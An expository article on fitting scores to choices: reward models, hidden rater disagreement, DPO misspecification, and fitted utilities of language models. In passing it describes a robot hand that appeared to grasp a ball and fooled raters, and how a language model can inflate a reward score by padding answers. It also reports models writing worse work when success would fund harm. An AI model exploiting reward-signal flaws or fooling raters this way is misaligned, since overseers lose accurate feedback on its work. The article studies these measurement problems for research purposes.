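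The worst inferences occur when the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's set. In one case, the person could choose only between two poor routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set contained that route and several shorter ones with less lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked lava and long routes. A few extreme cases account for the high average in the last row. The median regret was zero in every row, and the largest regret in any case was 24.7.

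Most of these sets were random, but Freedman and colleagues also tried a more natural bias, in which the person considers only routes that end at the goal. The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the person never considered it. The robot assumed that the person had considered and rejected that route, and its regret was 0.67.

They suggest that an analyst in doubt should assume the person had too many options rather than too few. A larger set usually contains something worse than the person's choice, which keeps the inference from pointing in exactly the wrong direction. This protection fails if the person had only one option, as the shopper did, because every pack the robot adds to the set may be better than the one in the basket.

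## Scores fitted to pairwise choices: reward models and the utilities of language models

Developers of language models usually ask people which of two answers is better, rather than inferring what they want from their behaviour. They then fit a score to these choices and treat it as a measure of quality. Researchers have also applied the method to language models, asking a model to choose between two outcomes and fitting a score for how much it seems to value each. Both kinds of score can predict further choices well while also reflecting factors their names don't mention, such as disagreement between raters or the wording of the question.

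### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score, s. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring A to B equal s_A − s_B. This has the same form as the choice rule in the learning experiments, with scores in place of learned values. Equal scores mean an even chance of preferring either answer, and a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scoring one. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour.

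Reading s as "how good the answer is" assumes that the raters share one set of values and differ only by random noise. It also assumes that they understand what they are judging and that only quality affects their choices.

### Raters who disagree

Suppose raters compare three answers, and 60% of them value the answers differently from the other 40%.

| Raters | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
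|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 6 | 1 | 0.2 |

Each rater always picks the answer they value more, so A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C every time. If each pair is compared equally often, the average win rates are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C.

The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model reproduces these three averages. With A's score set to 0, B's is 0.31 and C's is −1.24. The reward model ranks B first, although most raters prefer A to B and A's mean value is six times B's.

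Without C, A comes first, with a lead over B of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Adding C helps B more than A, because B always beats C. With C included, A comes first only if raters compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs. The pseudo-true scores therefore depend on the design, as the heating rate did in O'Hagan's example.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general version of this result. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects the raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as which group a rater belongs to. With unlimited data and equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, the fitted scores rank answers by their average win rate. This ranking is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate points for each rival that a voter ranks below it.

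Their example is a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to give that information a low score, even though it matters a great deal to the minority who need it.

The Borda count uses only each rater's ranking, so it would be the same if the majority valued A at 1.1 instead of 10. Every comparison would come out as before, but A's mean value would fall to 0.66, below B's. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method can always recover the order of the mean values from comparisons alone. However, the scores do rank answers by mean value if the variation between raters is independent across answers and has the same, reasonably regular distribution for each.

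The Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences, which hurts the low-income students but could be a useful safeguard elsewhere, so ranking B first is not necessarily a mistake. It is a mistake, however, to call the result the average value of the answer. The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the majority falsely ranked B last, B's average win rate would fall to 0.4 and A would come first.

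### Finding the disagreement

One check uses three answers to the same prompt. In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of the three choices are s_A − s_B, s_B − s_C and s_C − s_A, which always add up to zero. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) builds a measure from such triples that is zero exactly when some set of scores reproduces the preferences. In the example, A beats B and C equally often, so the model would have to give B and C the same score and predict an even split between them, but B always beats C. The fitted model's predictions are wrong by about 18 percentage points for every pair.

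The triangle check needs comparisons among at least three answers. With only two, the difference in scores can be set to match any win rate between 0 and 100%, so the check could not reveal the problem with the Pell Grant advice if raters saw only one answer with the information and one without.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a different check, in which the model estimates a distribution of scores for each answer. They then calculate

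r² = (variance of the mean scores across answers) / (that variance + the average variance within an answer).

A low r² suggests that much of the variation comes from something missing from the model's inputs. One test used a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. With a normal distribution for each score, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The combined data should give the lowest value, and did, but an analyst with only that data would not know what value to expect, or that the hidden context was the instruction given to the raters.

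They also tested the scores on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot. The table shows how often each model gave the harmful answer a higher score than a safe one.

| Model and training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
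| Distributional, combined, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, combined, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model in the table divides the range of scores into categories. Its cautious score is the 1st percentile of the estimated distribution, which penalises answers whose scores vary widely. The improvement comes from this caution, since its average score did worse than the ordinary model.

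If developers have recorded which instruction each rater received, they can avoid mixing the two instructions by training separate "helpful" and "harmless" scores. They still need to check that each score matches its name, because it can reflect differences between raters who received the same instruction, and it can carry information that its name doesn't describe, as the concept scores did.

### Length and style

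A reward model can learn raters' preference for long answers and still fit their choices well. Suppose the log-odds of a rater's choice equal the difference in quality plus 0.01 for each extra word. The fitted score is then quality + 0.01 × words, which reproduces every choice probability and passes the triangle check. Adding 100 words of padding raises an answer's score by 1, enough to turn an even choice into a 73% chance of winning. A language model trained on this score can raise it by writing more.

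Language models can also act as raters. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had panels of three language models compare pairs of texts without being told how the prompts differed. Urging the writer to make an effort lengthened essays by an average of 17 words and reports on technical incidents by 66. The panels tended to choose longer texts. The association between word count and choice was 0.20 for essays and 0.26 for incident reports. For depth of argument in the essays, the association was only 0.12.

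A longer essay may also contain a better argument, so these figures don't show that length itself swayed the judges. In another set of essays from the same study, where average length hardly differed between the two prompts, the association was 0.18 for word count and 0.24 for depth of argument. To separate the two influences, an analyst needs pairs in which length and quality don't vary together, such as the same answer with and without padding. Subtracting the effect of length from the score would also remove the value of any useful detail in the extra words.

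### What raters believe they saw

In an early experiment by Amodei and colleagues, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to be grasping it, and the raters approved. An analyst who takes this approval at face value would wrongly conclude that people like the hand to be in front of the ball.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes behaviour by a list of features and weights each feature by how much the rater likes it. The true value of the behaviour is the sum of each feature's actual strength times its weight. The rater's feedback is the same sum, calculated with the strengths the rater believes are present.

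One of their examples is a rater who checks code and overlooks a security vulnerability. Suppose the rater gives valid code 2 points and would deduct 5 for a vulnerability. Valid code with a vulnerability should then score −3, but the rater misses the vulnerability and gives it 2. If this happens every time, an analyst who assumes that the rater saw the vulnerability will infer a weight of 0 for vulnerabilities. If the rater misses half of them, least squares gives −2.5. The inferred weight depends on the rater's ignorance, as the inferred liking for walking did in the closed café example.

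Lang and Forré propose attributing the feedback to what the rater believed. If the rater never notices a vulnerability, the feedback doesn't determine its weight, and even a positive weight would fit. But if the rater notices one in even a single piece of code, the analyst can recover the −5, provided that the analyst knows what the rater believed each time and the other weights are identifiable. Lang and Forré prove that the true values can be recovered if every actual combination of features is a weighted sum of the combinations the rater believed were present.

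The main difficulty is knowing the beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest estimating them from the internal features of large AI models, and they show that an inexact description of the beliefs can suffice if it is flexible enough to represent the true one and still leaves no ambiguity. Their work is purely theoretical.

### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats

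β · log(probability of the answer now / probability before training)

as the answer's score and fits these scores with the Bradley–Terry model. The constant β controls how far the language model can move from its original behaviour.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) points out that a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so it can't produce every combination of scores. If the model can't produce the true scores, DPO approaches pseudo-true scores that depend on how often each pair of answers appears in the data.

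Their example has three answers, X, Y and Z, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The raters agree with each other and follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. But the language model has only one parameter, θ. It gives X, Y and Z probabilities in the ratio e^θ : e^−θ : 1, so it can make X more likely only by making Y less likely. Up to an added constant, the scores it can represent are α, −α and 0, where α = βθ. The best α depends on how often each pair of answers is compared.

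| Comparisons in the data | Fitted α | Answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Almost all X against Z | close to 1 | X |
| Almost all X against Y | close to −0.5 | Y |
| Almost all Y against Z | close to −2 | Y |
| Equal numbers of each | −0.43 | Y |

Comparing X with Z raises X's score, which lowers the score of the best answer, Y. X scores higher than Y once this comparison is about 3.6 times as common as each of the others. With β = 1 and α = 1, training lowers the average reward from 1 to 0.85.

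Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds a discrepancy term to each answer's score. They restrict the term to changes in reward that would not alter the best policy the language model can reach. In the example, X and Y must receive the same extra amount, so the fit finds α = −0.5 and an extra 1.5 for both, whatever the mix of comparisons. The restriction resembles Plumlee's orthogonality condition, which gave the wrong efficiency for the simple machine. That problem does not arise here because θ is only a tuning parameter.

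On two benchmarks and three small language models, AuxDPO improved accuracy more than DPO in all 12 comparisons. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on one dataset and tested on another set of preferred and rejected answers, AuxDPO raised accuracy by 32% relative to the original model, compared with 14% for DPO. These results support the method but are only indirect evidence for the diagnosis, because the extra variables could help in ways unrelated to reversed preferences.

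### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The prompt described the options as observations about the state of the world. The model had to say which implied state it would prefer, replying only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options.

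They fitted a random-utility model, which gives each outcome x a utility drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution,

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ).

This resembles the Bradley–Terry model, but the noise is normal and can differ between outcomes.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models made more coherent choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices better in larger models, and linear formulas could estimate the utilities from a model's internal activity. When the largest models answered open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika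 and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

Coherence is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. Someone who always picks the country that comes first in the alphabet produces no cycles, and a utility model will predict their choices perfectly. The open-ended answers are better evidence because they come from a different kind of question.

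### Exchange rates between lives

The most striking claims concern the value of different people's lives. For each group, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of saving N lives with the curve

U(N) = a · ln N + b,

and calculated how many lives in one group have the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, about ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan, and about ten Christian lives were worth one atheist life.

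If two groups have the same a, the exchange rate between them is exp((b₂ − b₁)/a), so it is very sensitive to a. A rate of ten to one requires a utility difference of 2.3 when a is 1, but only 0.46 when a is 0.2, and at that value a further 0.14 doubles the rate. If a model's choices depend little on the number of lives, a slight tendency to favour one country will therefore look like an enormous difference in value.

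### Order, forced choices and wording

Language models sometimes choose "A" whichever outcome it stands for. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked "A" whichever was listed first. When the amount was $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when the amount was $1,000, it chose the car in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues argue that always answering "A" indicates indifference in a forced choice. They found that averaging over both orders, which turns such answers into an even split, made the utilities better at predicting held-out choices.

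A bias towards "A" that outweighs a weak preference would produce the same pattern. The better predictions don't show which explanation is right, because a utility model with no term for position will fit better once averaging over the two orders has removed the effect of position, whatever caused it. Suppose value adds 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing an outcome, and position adds 3 in one order and subtracts 3 in the other. The model then chooses the outcome 97% of the time in one order and 8% in the other. The average of 52% implies log-odds of only 0.09, while a separate term for position would recover the 0.5. Averaging can hide a weak preference, but position effects of this kind would not create a ranking of countries.

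Forced choice is a more serious problem for the exchange rates. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. It chose "no preference" for every pair. On a four-point scale without that option, it again favoured some countries over others. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings rather than fitting utility curves, so they did not recalculate the exchange rates.

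Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, noting that a model may deny preferring one country's people when asked outright, while its choices show a preference. Forced choices are also a common way to measure human preferences. The ranking on the four-point scale suggests some consistent tendency, but either a weak tie-breaking habit or a belief that some lives matter more could produce it. The neutral answer is no more trustworthy on its own, since training may simply have taught the model to give it.

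A sharper test would compare unequal numbers of people. If GPT-4o really values one Japanese life as much as ten American ones, it should save one Japanese person rather than five Americans, even when it is allowed to answer "no preference". A model that uses nationality only to break ties should save the five Americans.

The evidence on whether wording changes the utilities is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues varied the language, spelling, labels and phrasing of their questions, and the utilities from different versions correlated strongly. But when outcomes range from an asteroid strike to a free kayak, utilities can correlate strongly even if the order of a few similar outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, changes completely. Their examples of different phrasing, such as asking which option the model would "select", also leave open whether the model is judging a piece of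 news or deciding whom to save.

Khan and colleagues found survey answers much less stable. Reversing the order of the reply options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed five leading models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. When the models rated job applicants' cover letters, asking for reasons first significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions.

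In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average language model chose a premium product more than twice as often when the prompt presented the purchase as a pleasure rather than a practical need. A single utility for the product can't describe the choices under both framings, and a score fitted under one framing includes the effect of that framing. Human choices also depend on context, so this dependence alone doesn't show that a model has no preferences.

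### Testing the score outside the questionnaire

A score that measures value should agree with answers to other kinds of questions about value, and should predict what the model does when the task changes. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether answers to different questions about money agree. For example, someone who would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another should be indifferent between the first item and the second plus $10. Language models made such judgements on behalf of a person whose preferences the models had read, and no single utility function could summarise their replies faithfully. This result concerns models' estimates of a person's values, but the same check would work for a model's own values.

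Games test whether a fitted preference carries over to another task. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to questions and used them to predict outcomes in the final round of several games. Players in a final round have no later rounds to plan for, so a wrong assumption about discounting can't distort the comparison. The predictions still differed from what the models did, most consistently in how much money the models won for themselves.

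Zhou and Ackerman tested whether language models do better work when the outcome at stake has a higher fitted utility. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt named an outcome that a sponsor would fund if the work won, taken from either the top or the bottom third of that model's utility ranking.

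| Difference between the prompts | Text expected to be better or worse | How often judges chose it |
|---|---|---|
| High- or low-utility outcome | High-utility | 51.2% |
| Urged to make an effort, or not | Urged | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" or "skilled" | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or none | Harmful | 40.5% |

The result for utilities is no better than chance, and it was no better when the utilities differed more. The other rows show that the writing could improve and that the judges could detect improvement. The last row also shows that the models took some account of consequences, since they wrote worse when success would fund something harmful.

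This is good evidence against reading the fitted utilities as incentives for effort, although Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models available. The utilities could still influence other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A fitted utility might therefore describe what a model recommends without describing what it works towards, so each use of the score needs its own test.
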